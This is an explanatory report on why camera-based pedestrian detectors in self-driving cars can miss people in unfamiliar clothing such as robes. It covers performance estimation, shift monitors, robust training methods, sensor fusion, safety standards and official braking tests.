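Estimating a detector's accuracy from its average confidence score fails in two ways in a new place. First, the scores may no longer match how often the detector is right. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) concludes that, for radar detectors, such estimates tend to be too high under distribution shift. Second, the average leaves out everyone the detector misses. Suppose that at home the detector finds 95 of 100 people with an average score of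 0.9, and in the new city it finds 50 of 100, also with an average score of 0.9. The estimate stays the same, although recall has fallen by almost half.

Newer methods examine the boxes a detector draws around objects. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) switches off random parts of the detector's features and measures how far its boxes move. Boxes that stay in place suggest an accurate detector. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses the many overlapping candidate boxes that a detector produces before it merges them. If the candidates around a final box also have high scores, the detection is probably right. If the final box has a low score but candidates still cluster around it, the detector is probably making a mistake there.

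Yoo and colleagues added noise, blur, fog, snow and other distortions to labelled images and worked out how these two signals relate to mean average precision. They then applied the formula to datasets they had left out. Across four detectors and nine pedestrian datasets, the estimate was typically off by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence and 6.2 for box stability.

That is accurate enough to reveal a large drop in performance. It is less clear whether the estimate would work for clothing, since none of the distortions changed what people wore. If the detector gave a robed person a score of 0.45, it might well produce a cluster of low-scoring candidates around them, which would correctly lower the estimate. Yoo and colleagues interpret such clusters as places with no real object, but a person the detector narrowly missed could produce one too. A person with no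 candidates near them would leave the estimate unchanged, so the missing-box problem remains for people the detector misses completely.

A small labelled sample avoids all these assumptions. If annotators mark 200 randomly chosen people each week and the detector found 85% of them, its true recall is probably within about 5 points of that. The result arrives days later, too late to protect the person in front of the car, but it shows whether the label-free estimate can be trusted in this city.

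### Handing over control beyond a limit

A monitor is useful only if its alarm triggers a response. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, propose measuring how far the current image has shifted from the training images and, if the shift exceeds a fixed limit, stopping the vehicle or handing control to a human.

The idea was tested in a simple simulation of a car on a track, run in a game engine. A neural network predicted the steering angle from each image, and there were no pedestrians. The only shift was a change in brightness, made by adding or subtracting the same amount from every pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. The steering stayed reliable with changes of up to about 40 and failed somewhere between 40 and 80.

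To measure the shift, they compared histograms, which count how many pixels have each value. The overlap between two normalised histograms P and Q is

H(P, Q) = Σᵥ min(P(v), Q(v))

The similarity score for two histograms is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. Sikar and Garcez say the car should give up control when the score falls below 0.40.

Their results for 20 random pairs of frames from the same simulator show how rough this limit is. With no change in brightness, every pair overlapped by at least 0.61, and with a change of 80, none reached 0.40, so the limit separated all of those cases. But with a change of 40, which they regard as safe, 14 of the 40 comparisons fell below the limit, and the car would have handed over control even though the steering should still have worked.

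The rule would also not help with clothing. A pedestrian 50 pixels wide and 150 tall covers about 0.4% of a 1920 × 1080 image, so a robe that changed every one of those pixels would lower the overlap by at most 0.004. Measuring the shift in an encoder's features might be more sensitive to the robe, but the developers would still have to find the point at which the detector starts to miss people, which may differ between robes, fog and darkness.

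A complete handover is also a disruptive response to a false alarm. A driver who is not paying attention needs time to take over, and a driverless car has to stop or wait for remote help. Slowing down is less disruptive. The car in the braking example at the beginning hit a person 25 metres ahead because it detected them one second late. At 30 km/h instead of 50, with the same delay and the same brakes, it would stop after about 17 metres. Driving at 30 km/h through a crowded market could therefore be justified even if most of the monitor's alarms were false, but stopping every few seconds could not.

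## Making a detector depend less on clothing

Slowing down gives the car more time, but its detector still scores the woman in the robe at 0.45. The developers can raise that score by changing the training pictures or the training objective, or by adapting the detector to the new city. They can also change the car's rules so that a low score matters less. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on image classifiers with one known shortcut, such as the background behind a bird. No one appears to have published a test of them on pedestrians' clothing.

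### Which pictures to add

More footage from the training city hardly helps. In the two-cue example, a person with a clear body shape and unfamiliar clothes gets the score

s = ln 9 + ln(u / 0.98)

Here ln 9, or 2.20, is the weight of the body shape, u is the share of people in the training pictures who lack familiar clothing, and 0.98 is the share of other objects that lack it. The detector finds this person only if s is above zero, so u must be more than 0.98 / 9, or 10.9%. In the training city u is 2%. If the developers film the same streets for another year, u will stay at 2%, and the detector will only learn the same weight more exactly.

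Developers could raise u, the share of people in the training pictures who wear unfamiliar clothes, above 10.9% by taking about 19% of all the people in the pictures from the new city, where half wear such clothes. They could also keep the home pictures and show the network each person in unfamiliar clothes six times as often as everyone else. Either change would make the detector wrongly accept 11.8% of other objects instead of 2%, as calculated earlier.

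A real network can avoid some of that problem by learning what a robe looks like, since few signposts look like robes. It needs examples of many different robes, which repeating the same twenty people doesn't provide. If one person in 1,000 wears a robe at home, annotators have to label two million people to collect 2,000 in robes, compared with 4,000 people in a city where half wear them.

Companies do notice when more data from a street would add little. In *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, the journalist Saskia Koopman reports that residents of Shoreditch complained about Waymo's cars repeatedly reversing down a narrow street at night. Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, said the cars had been collecting data and now avoided the street because the company had enough from that area. He also said that more diverse data improves the company's models.

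### How much local data companies report using

The most specific figures come from Wayve, a British company that trains one driving model for many countries. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the model at first drove worse in the United States than in Britain. It improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving and came close to the British level after 500 hours, which Wayve collected in eight weeks. Autonomous Vehicle International adds that training on a mixture of British, American and German data worked better in every region than training on local data alone.

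The model's first drives in Germany went three times better than its first in the United States. Wayve credits the more varied training data. Germans also drive on the right, as Americans do, so the model had already learned one of the biggest differences from Britain.

EVMagz reports that the performance of Wayve's system in Japan doubled within a month with 1% local data, and that after three months the company had a single model for all its markets with 2% Japanese data. UKTN (2025) notes that the doubling refers to the company's internal metric. Because the total amount of data is undisclosed, other developers can't use these percentages to work out how many hours to film.

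Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes taking one model to 90 cities without retraining it. The company had no earlier data for about 13 of those cities (14%). A human supervised the driving, so finishing a route doesn't show that the software would have been safe alone.

Waymo's preparations take longer, partly because its cars will run without a driver. In London, its staff drove tens of thousands of miles manually before the software began driving with specialists behind the wheel (Waymo, 2026). The company also used those miles to build a simulation of the city. In Tokyo, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu have been collecting data for Waymo since April 2025. Waymo was still validating the system there in September 2026, and according to its *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, the launch depends on completing that work and getting official approval.

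The Chinese company Momenta began preparing to operate in Europe in 2021 and opened a public trial in Munich in November 2026, with a safety officer in every car. Gasgoo's *Chinese Robotaxis Expand Overseas, Face Scrutiny from European Passengers* (2026) points out that European privacy law covers recordings of pedestrians' characteristics and restricts sending them abroad. Developers need those recordings to balance the kinds of clothing in their training data.

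None of these reports gives the share of pedestrians the software detected, either overall or by clothing. Driving scores can improve without better pedestrian detection, for example because a car has learned to turn right on red. The 500 hours therefore suggest how quickly a model trained on varied data can learn local traffic, but they are a poor guide to how many training examples of people in robes it needs.

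Public data can fill some of the gap. NVIDIA offers 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. The data is varied, but it averages only about 40 minutes per city, so it probably shows few people in any one local garment.

### Pedestrians made by software

A developer with too few pictures of people in robes can generate more by editing existing ones. In the two-cue example, redrawing about 9% of the people in the home footage in robes would be enough to push u past the limit. Each edited picture keeps its original street, light and label, so clothing becomes a less reliable cue while body shape stays as reliable as before.

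*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) proposes a general version of this approach for classifiers. Its software changes only the misleading property of a picture, which gives a rare group as much variety as a common one. Waymo can generate whole scenes. The company says its model produces matching camera and lidar data and lets engineers change a scene with a written request, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026).

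Philip Koopman, the safety researcher quoted earlier on edge cases, is doubtful. "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" he asks in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waymo replied that, by its own count, its cars had far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. That record is good evidence about the places where Waymo drove those miles, but it provides little evidence about clothes that are rare there.

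Koopman's objection is strongest when the same generator makes both the training and test pictures. If the generator draws every robe too stiffly, the detector can learn stiff robes and still pass the test. The detector could also learn to recognise people by traces of editing, especially if the developers edit only people. They can reduce that risk by running some cars and signposts through the same software, and they should test the detector on real people in real robes.

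### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss. Suppose 98% of people in the training data wear trousers and 2% wear robes, and the developers can choose between two detectors.

| | Loss for trousers | Loss for robes | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.138 | 2.0 |
| Detector B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |

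A logarithmic loss of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.14, so detector A typically misses people in robes. Detector B gives both groups a probability of about 0.74 and finds them, but ordinary training selects A.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) prefers B, because it looks for the network settings θ that minimise the average loss of whichever group g has the highest:

min over θ of [ max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(θ; x, y) ]

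The sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. In practice, the software keeps raising the weight of the group on which the detector performs worst.

Group DRO failed at first on large networks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Ordinary training and group DRO both classified 41.1% of the worst group correctly on new pictures. Both networks had memorised the training set, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had little left to improve.

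They then added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the networks from memorising. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst group rose to 86.7%, while its average accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.5%. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached 37.8% on the worst group. A detector with millions of adjustable numbers could just as easily memorise a few hundred robed pedestrians, so its developers would need to check its loss on people who were not in its training data.

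### Keeping the cues and refitting the weights

The earlier calculation got the detector to recognise the robed pedestrian by changing only the clothing weights and keeping the cues the same. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) do much the same with a real network in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train the network in the ordinary way, discard the last layer, which turns features into an answer, and fit a new one on a small set of pictures in which the shortcut does not work.

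The main test was Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that pastes water birds and land birds onto pictures of water or land. Of its 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a water bird on land. A network trained without any such exceptions still learned a good deal about birds' features, but its last layer gave them too little weight. Its accuracy on the worst-scoring group of pictures was 38.4% with the usual scenery and 94% with a plain grey background.

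The table shows the accuracy Kirichenko and colleagues report for each dataset's worst group. "Training twice" means training one network, then training again with more weight on the pictures the first network got wrong.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | Celebrity hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Training twice | validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
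| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | training and validation sets | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| New last layer | validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The balanced subset comes within about two points of group DRO on Waterbirds, even though it leaves out at least 95% of the data. The smallest of the four groups has 56 pictures, so the subset can contain at most 224. If the groups keep their training proportions, the robust methods lower average accuracy. On Waterbirds, for instance, training a new last layer lowers it from 98.1% to 94.2%.

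A new last layer works only if the network has already learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated a version of an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image contained a digit and a vehicle, and either could be used to predict the label. They could not recover the vehicle well from the network's features when the digit predicted the label every time, but they could when it did so 99% of the time. A few people in robes in the original training data may therefore help far more than their number suggests.

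Earlier layers also affect how much a network relies on shape. Refitting only the last layer on pictures without their normal texture raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Some detectors also discard unlikely regions of the image before the last layer processes them, so if the robed woman's region is discarded, a new last layer cannot detect her.

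*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies* also objects that the groups become tiny when there are several shortcuts. Three shortcuts with two values each, such as robes, headgear and position in the road, divide people into eight groups, and the rarest might contain three photographs.

### Looking for weights that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data from several places and tries to find features φ for which one classifier w is the best choice in all of them. In symbols, it minimises

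Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ φ), with the condition that w is the best classifier for φ in every place e

where Rₑ is the average loss in place e. In the clothing example, body shape deserves a weight of ±2.20 in both cities. Missing trousers deserve −3.89 in the training city and −0.67 in the new one. No single clothing weight suits both, so the method should drop clothing and keep shape.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs at least one training city where trousers are a poor sign of a person. If every training city is cool, trousers are equally reliable in all of them, so IRM keeps them as a feature. Even when IRM works, it discards useful information, because a detector whose clothing weights are right for its city finds more people than one that uses shape alone.

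Specialised training methods have had disappointing results. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with such methods, including IRM and group DRO, by training 45,900 networks on seven collections of images. It tested each network on a kind of image, such as sketches, that had been left out of training. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. Ordinary training also did better than in earlier published results, partly because the networks were larger and the crop and colour of the training pictures were randomly changed.

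A colour test shows how little IRM and group DRO can help. Colour predicted the right answer in the training data but the wrong one in the hardest test. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports accuracies in that test of 21.1% for ordinary training, 21.5% for IRM and 21.2% for group DRO. Guessing would score 50%, and the paper's proposed method reached 59.9%.

These results probably differ from the large gains on birds and hair mainly because the groups were defined differently. Sagawa and colleagues told the software which pictures broke the shortcut, such as water birds on land. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz grouped the pictures by source. For the car, group DRO could benefit a lot from clothing labels such as "robe" and "trousers", but would gain almost nothing from city labels such as "Oslo" and "Bergen".

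### Groups that nobody has labelled

Someone has to write those labels, and must first suspect that the detector relies on clothing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group DRO needs the labels for every training and validation picture and that they are often unavailable. Some methods train without labels, but *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) observes that these methods all still use labels to choose the final model. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tries to find the groups automatically, but still measures success on groups that people defined in advance.

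Training twice avoids labelling most of the data. In the earlier example with 1,000 home pedestrians, people in other clothing accounted for just over half of the misses, so they would get just over half of the extra weight. Some of the rest would go to distant people and to annotators' mistakes. No method can give extra weight to an outfit that never appears in the footage.

Developers with footage from several cities can at least choose between models sensibly by training on all but one city, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each city. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this procedure, which assumes that the next city will differ from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other. That assumption does not hold well when five of the cities are cool and one is hot.

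### Aligning unlabelled footage

Footage from the new city is cheap, but labelling it is expensive. Hoffman and Prabhu's tutorial *Responsible CV* (2022) puts the price of labelling every pixel of a street picture at $10 to $12. In 2016, Judy Hoffman and colleagues presented the first method for adapting pixel-labelling software to a new city without any labels from that city.

It used adversarial alignment. A second network, the domain classifier, looks at the features and guesses which city each picture came from. The main network learns to give correct answers on the labelled home pictures while making that guess as hard as possible, so it minimises

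task loss − λ · domain classifier's loss

where λ sets the balance. Once the domain classifier can do no better than chance, features from both cities look alike, and a last layer trained at home should work in both.

Feature alignment goes wrong when the two cities contain different shares of people. Suppose a detector makes no mistakes at home, where 10 of every 100 candidate boxes contain a person, and is then used in a crowded market in the other city, where 40 do. If alignment succeeds completely, the last layer receives the same mixture of features in both places. It therefore labels 10 boxes in 100 as people in the market too, and misses at least 30 of the 40 people there. On an empty road, the same process would cause false alarms.

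Hoffman and Prabhu point out this weakness in alignment methods, which implicitly assume that each class makes up a similar share of the training data and the new data. The 2016 method also carried over the typical layout of the streets in its training data, including where each class tends to appear. That helps between similar cities, but it could make detection worse in a market where people walk in the road.

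In self-training, the network's own answers on the new pictures serve as labels, and the shares no longer need to match. A common version lowers the entropy of each answer,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.5, so training pushes every probability away from the middle. A person who scores 0.55 moves towards 1. The robed woman at 0.45 moves towards 0, and the detector becomes more certain that she is not there.

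Prabhu and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing the network several altered copies of each picture. Training raised the network's confidence when most of its answers agreed and lowered it when they didn't. On a set of classification tests in which both the pictures and the proportion in each class changed, their method averaged 81.4%, compared with 77.8% for the next best method and 66.8% without adaptation. Checking for agreement protects less well against a clothing shortcut, because a robe hides the legs however the picture is cropped.

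Test-time adaptation does the same kind of training while the system is in use. The influential TENT method adjusts a small number of scaling values inside the network to lower the entropy of its predictions on incoming images. Later methods skip unreliable images or regularly restore part of the original network, so that errors do not build up over a long drive. But after an hour of adaptation, a car is no longer using the detector its developers tested. They could instead adapt the detector overnight on recorded footage and repeat the clothing tests before releasing it.

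### Detectors fitted to one street

Before large neural networks became dominant, some researchers stopped trying to build one detector that worked everywhere. For *What Makes a Place?*, Hawke, Bewley and Posner (2017) drove the same one-kilometre loop in Oxford twice. They used one lap to build a small pedestrian detector for each point on the route. On the other lap, the software loaded the detector for the car's position.

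Fitting detectors to neighbouring frames raised average precision to 0.689, from 0.483 for a general detector of the same type. A much slower neural network scored 0.588. Detectors fitted to 10 or 100 frames did best, while those fitted to 1,000 scored only 0.450, because such a simple model could not separate people from so many different backgrounds. Modern networks have far more capacity, so they have less to gain from this kind of fitting.

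All the local detectors started from the same general collection of people, and on the route they learned mainly the background. That teaches them nothing about robes, but it might help indirectly. A detector that has learned the local litter bins raises fewer false alarms, so its developers can lower the threshold enough to detect the woman who scores 0.45.

In *Towards Domain Generalization in Object Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) try to build a detector that works in places it has no data from. Their example of a spurious cue is the pavement, where most pedestrians in the training pictures walk. Their method weights each candidate box so that features such as "pavement" and "human shape" occur together no more often than chance would predict. They report that existing methods for classifiers failed on detection and that theirs did better. Like other reweighting methods, it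 needs some training examples of people in the road to give more weight to.

### When the camera has to agree

Lidar and radar can detect people whatever they are wearing, and companies increasingly combine them with cameras. The Dubai Media Office describes a robotaxi with more than 40 sensors, including lidar, radar and cameras. Nissan plans to pair Wayve's software with 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar, according to S&P Global's *Nissan's next-gen ProPILOT combines Wayve AI and Ground Truth Perception*.

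How much the extra sensors help depends on the fusion rule. Suppose the camera finds 60% of people in robes, the lidar finds 95% of upright objects in the car's path, and their misses are independent.

| Rule | People in robes the car brakes for |
|---|---|
| Camera alone | 60% |
| Lidar and camera must both detect the person | 57% |
| Either one is enough | 98% |

If the car waits for the camera to confirm a person, adding a lidar makes detection slightly worse. The lidar's 95% detection rate doesn't help with people the camera misses.

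The alternative is for the car to avoid any solid object in its path, using only the object's position, size and motion. This covers a robed woman, a fallen tree and a cow, so whether the car stops for the woman no longer depends on how the software scores her clothing.

The drawback is that the car will also brake for things that are not solid or not really there, such as steam, spray, a drifting plastic bag or a reflection. Suppose 1% of lidar frames contain a false object, at ten frames a second. A car that braked every time would do so 360 times an hour. If it waited for three such frames in a row, and the errors were independent, it would brake falsely about once in 28 hours. The wait takes 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would still brake falsely about 360 times a day, and each time the driver behind would have to react.

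Errors in successive frames are often not independent. A cloud of dust stays in place for far more than three frames, so false braking may become most common in the hot, dusty city where the camera is also least reliable. Radar works better in dust, but many driver-assistance systems ignore stationary radar reflections, so they can miss a person standing still along with signs and metal covers.

A car can make false alarms less disruptive by easing off for an unidentified object and braking hard only if the object is still there as it gets closer. If the object turns out to be a plastic bag, driving 50 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h adds only 2.4 seconds.

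Obstacle-first braking responds only to objects in the path or moving towards it. To allow for someone at the kerb who might step out, the car still has to recognise them as a person.

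## Deciding whether a vehicle may be used in a new place

No remedy prevents every miss, so someone has to decide whether a car misses few enough people to drive in a particular city. Regulators and testing bodies check parts of that decision, but they check very little about how pedestrians' clothing affects detection, and developers mostly set their own standard for it.

### One city, from stated conditions to launch

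Suppose the hypothetical car's developers want to run a driverless service in a city where 60% of pedestrians wear clothes that only 2% of people wore in the training footage. The car's operational design domain covers urban roads with limits of up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather or light rain, between 0 and 35 °C, but does not mention pedestrians. On a mild day, the car would therefore be inside its operational design domain on a street where most pedestrians wear clothes that were rare in its training footage.

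A condition on a vehicle's use is useful only if the car or its operator can tell when it no longer holds. The car can measure rain and pull over, but if it fails to detect people in robes, it cannot tell when they are present, so adding "pedestrians in trousers" to the list of conditions would not help. Because of this weakness, the developers have to limit something they control, such as streets, speeds or hours, or else keep the car out of the city.

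They next list what differs in the new place. Besides clothing, the list might include dust, afternoons of 45 °C and people walking in the road. Even two nearby countries can differ more than a developer would guess. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, examined crashes in which a pedestrian crossed straight in front of a car. In a German database, 23% of these crashes happened at a designated crossing, compared with 61% in a Swedish one. The German data cover only crashes with an injury and the Swedish data come from insurance claims, which may explain part of the gap.

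The developers then test the whole car, including its brakes and other sensors, on the differences they have listed. They count late detections, meaning encounters in which the car recognises someone too late to stop. Their limit is 0.2% of encounters. The results below are invented.

| | Familiar dress | Local dress | Whole city (40% familiar, 60% local) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original car, 50 km/h | 0.10% | 0.80% | 0.52% |
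| Retrained on local footage, 50 km/h | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.19% |
| Retrained on local footage, 30 km/h | 0.05% | 0.12% | 0.09% |

The original car fails, although in the training city its overall rate was only 0.11%. The retrained car passes at 50 km/h if the limit applies to the average and fails if it applies to each group. The group limit is the better choice because in a neighbourhood where 90% of people wear local dress, the retrained car's average rate would be 0.235%, which is over the limit.

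At 30 km/h the car passes either way, so the developers open the service on slow streets first. They don't run it in darkness, dust storms or temperatures above 35 °C until they have tested those conditions, so there may be no service on summer afternoons.

Developers can gather much of the evidence for this decision by testing the car with a human supervising at the wheel. If 20 supervised cars each meet 15 relevant pedestrians a day, 180 of the 300 will be in local dress. By the rule of three, 1,500 such encounters without a late detection would support the 0.2% limit, and the cars would collect those in just over eight days. But a car with a true rate of 0.12% has only about a one-in-six chance of getting through 1,500 encounters without a late detection, so a realistic programme would take months. If the supervising driver brakes first, the developers also have to replay the recording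 to work out what the car would have done before they can count the encounter.

After launch, crashes are too rare to serve as the main warning. Suppose 50 driverless cars have 750 relevant encounters a day between them, and one late detection in 1,000 injures somebody. If a software update pushed the share of encounters with a late detection from 0.09% back up to 0.52%, the service would injure about 1.4 people a year, with roughly a one-in-four chance of no injuries in a whole year. But late detections would rise from about 5 a week to 27, which reviewers could notice within a week or two by tracing recorded detections backwards, as described earlier.

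### What three safety standards require

Three published standards cover much of this process. None of them contains a clothing test.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. A detector that misses a robed woman because it learned to look for trousers is working as built, so a standard about broken parts would not cover it. In ISO 21448's terms, the reliance on trousers is a functional insufficiency, and the robe is a triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

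The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep watching for new ones after the vehicle goes on sale. A developer who searches carefully in a city where many people wear robes ought to discover that the car relies on clothing to recognise people. But the developer also draws up the list of triggering conditions and proposes the level of risk to accept. If nobody on the team thinks of clothing, the analysis can omit it and still look thorough.

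ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles and covers data in more detail. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.) Under it, datasets have their own safety requirements. Developers have to describe the inputs the system will meet, use that description to work out what the data must contain, and check the data for gaps. They also have to keep training and test data suitably independent.

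Of the three, this one is most likely to expose the clothing problem before any car drives in the new city, because comparing 2% with 60% only requires counting outfits in street photographs. It works only if the description of the inputs includes clothing. A developer who writes "adult pedestrians, day and night" can fill that category with people in trousers and find no gap.

UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, whose doubts about simulated training data came up earlier, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It includes long lists of things that developers have forgotten, and developers must justify leaving out any relevant item. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements in service that show whether the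 argument still holds. The weekly count of late detections would be one such measurement.

In the example, a claim that "the car detects pedestrians in this city" would need evidence about pedestrians in this city. An assessor who knew the city would ask for detection results for each type of clothing, which the developers would struggle to provide from footage of the training city. But UL 4600 does not set a pass mark for detection, so an assessor who did not know the city might accept an overall recall figure.

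All three standards therefore work best when somebody already suspects that clothing affects whether the system recognises people, because they give that person good grounds to demand data. They are much less effective at prompting that suspicion, and a compulsory test with a differently dressed dummy would help do that.

### What the dummies wear in official braking tests

Official tests of automatic emergency braking don't currently provide such a test, but they could. In Europe, Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests influence what manufacturers build even though they are not law. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (July 2026 version) includes an adult walking or running across the road and a child emerging from behind parked cars. The car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h, by day and by night. The protocol refers laboratories to an international standard for the dummies, ISO 19206-2:2018,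 which specifies a black top and blue trousers.

Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that manufacturers can tune a system to fixed test conditions without making it equally reliable on real roads. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol therefore adds "robustness layers", which are variations on the basic tests. One layer, called appearance, covers differences in a pedestrian's colour, accessories or shape, which would include a robe.

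Manufacturers submit evidence from their own driving to show that a system recognises pedestrians of different appearance, because no laboratory tests this. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) sets out what to send, including at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, of the system correctly classifying pedestrians of different appearance. The form has spaces for the detection rate and for the share of driving done at night, on wet roads or under cloud, but not for the country or the kinds of clothing. Manufacturers may also leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive.

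If a car detected only 60 of 100 people in robes, its maker could still pick three clips from the 60 successes. The maker could also leave out robes and send three clips of people in red coats. But Euro NCAP presents the form as a check that the manufacturer has made reasonable efforts, not as a measurement. Little of the score is at stake, since pedestrian crossing tests are worth 5 points and all the robustness layers together account for half a point.

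The variations that laboratories run on the track do not change the pedestrian's clothes. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes 13 arrangements of clutter for the pedestrian tests, including bollards, parked bicycles and poles 23, 12 and 7 centimetres thick. Other variations change the pedestrian's speed or starting point, rearrange the parked cars, or add the glare of oncoming headlights.

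Euro NCAP's researchers have already varied pedestrians' clothing on a test track. During development, Palao and colleagues tried a high-visibility jacket and a dark dress, among other variations, in a test where an adult runs across the road. A working draft of the new scheme also gave reflective and dark clothing as examples of a changed appearance. The large losses the researchers report involved parked vehicles, traffic cones and partly hidden pedestrians, so the trials do not show that the dress caused problems. They dropped some variations for reasons of feasibility, repeatability or relevance.

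A dark dress may be the closest any official programme has come to testing a robe. The next major revision is due in 2029. Petersson and colleagues, whose project helped design the current variations, also cite earlier tests in which performance fell when clothing, traffic, light and weather varied.

The weather in these tests is also mild. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026), which covers manoeuvres such as reversing, requires a dry track, a temperature between 5 and 40 °C, no rain or snow, and at least a kilometre of visibility. These conditions make results repeatable, but a good score is little evidence of how a vehicle will perform on a dusty afternoon at 45 °C or a snowy morning.

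In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule called FMVSS 127. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a summary by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the rule requires automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians on nearly all new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) by 1 September 2029. The test mannequins represent people in a long-sleeved black shirt and long blue trousers. The tests vary the light and the pedestrian's movement but not the outfit, so the hypothetical car that recognises people by their clothing could pass every pedestrian test.

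NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended the rule that November, correcting, among other things, an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian. The 2029 deadline may be delayed. In March 2026 it still stood, but regulators were drafting a two-year extension and a court challenge was on hold. NHTSA had also planned to include pedestrian braking in its consumer ratings from the 2026 model year, but NHTSA (2025) postponed this by one model year.

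The rule shows that outside testing can change official requirements. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute had asked for tests in the dark after finding that existing systems did poorly there. NHTSA included them in the rule. Adding tests with reflective clothing or robes in the same way would probably take several years, since manufacturers have more than five years to comply with the current rule.

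### How driverless services have entered new countries

Robotaxi operators follow roughly the staged process in the example, as in Waymo's preparations in London and Tokyo and Momenta's in Munich, described earlier.

Abu Dhabi is the nearest real counterpart to the hypothetical city. It is hot and often dusty, and many people there wear robes. The Chinese company WeRide began carrying passengers there in 2021 with safety operators on board, and in autumn 2025 it received a permit for commercial rides without them. Four years of local driving would give WeRide plenty of footage of local dress, so it is reasonable to guess that its software handles it fairly well. But the company does not appear to have published detection rates by clothing. The permit is evidence that regulators were satisfied, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether they checked how well the software detects people in local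 dress.

Operators can pause service in dangerous weather, but they don't have this remedy for unfamiliar clothing. Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco area on 25 December 2025 after the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning. A public body had measured the hazard, so the company could act before its cars encountered it.

No agency issues warnings about clothes, but some changes in dress follow the calendar. An operator could expect more robes around a large mosque on Fridays, costumes at carnival, and heavy coats in the first cold week of the year. It could lower speeds or put supervisors back in the cars on those days until it had results for those conditions. It could not schedule such precautions for a gradual change in fashion.

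Pausing also limits the evidence an operator can collect. If a service always stops in dust storms, its driverless record includes no driving in them, so the operator cannot use that record to argue for driving in them. It has to collect that evidence separately, under supervision.

### Launch in stages, or test first?

Developers and their critics can agree on all of these steps but disagree about their order. Some think staged expansion with monitoring is enough, while others think independent testers should first check how the car handles local dress and weather.

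Supporters of staged expansion can point out that a few dozen track runs with a dummy will reveal a car that misses a third of people in robes, but not one that misses one in 500. Only large amounts of real driving can measure a rate that low. Software changes every few weeks, so an official result can be out of date before anyone publishes it. Manufacturers may also be tempted to train their cars for a fixed test, as Palao and colleagues acknowledge. If the car is already safer overall than human drivers, each month of delay also leads to avoidable deaths.

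The last argument needs care because a service could injure fewer people in total than human drivers do and still be more dangerous than human drivers for women in abayas.

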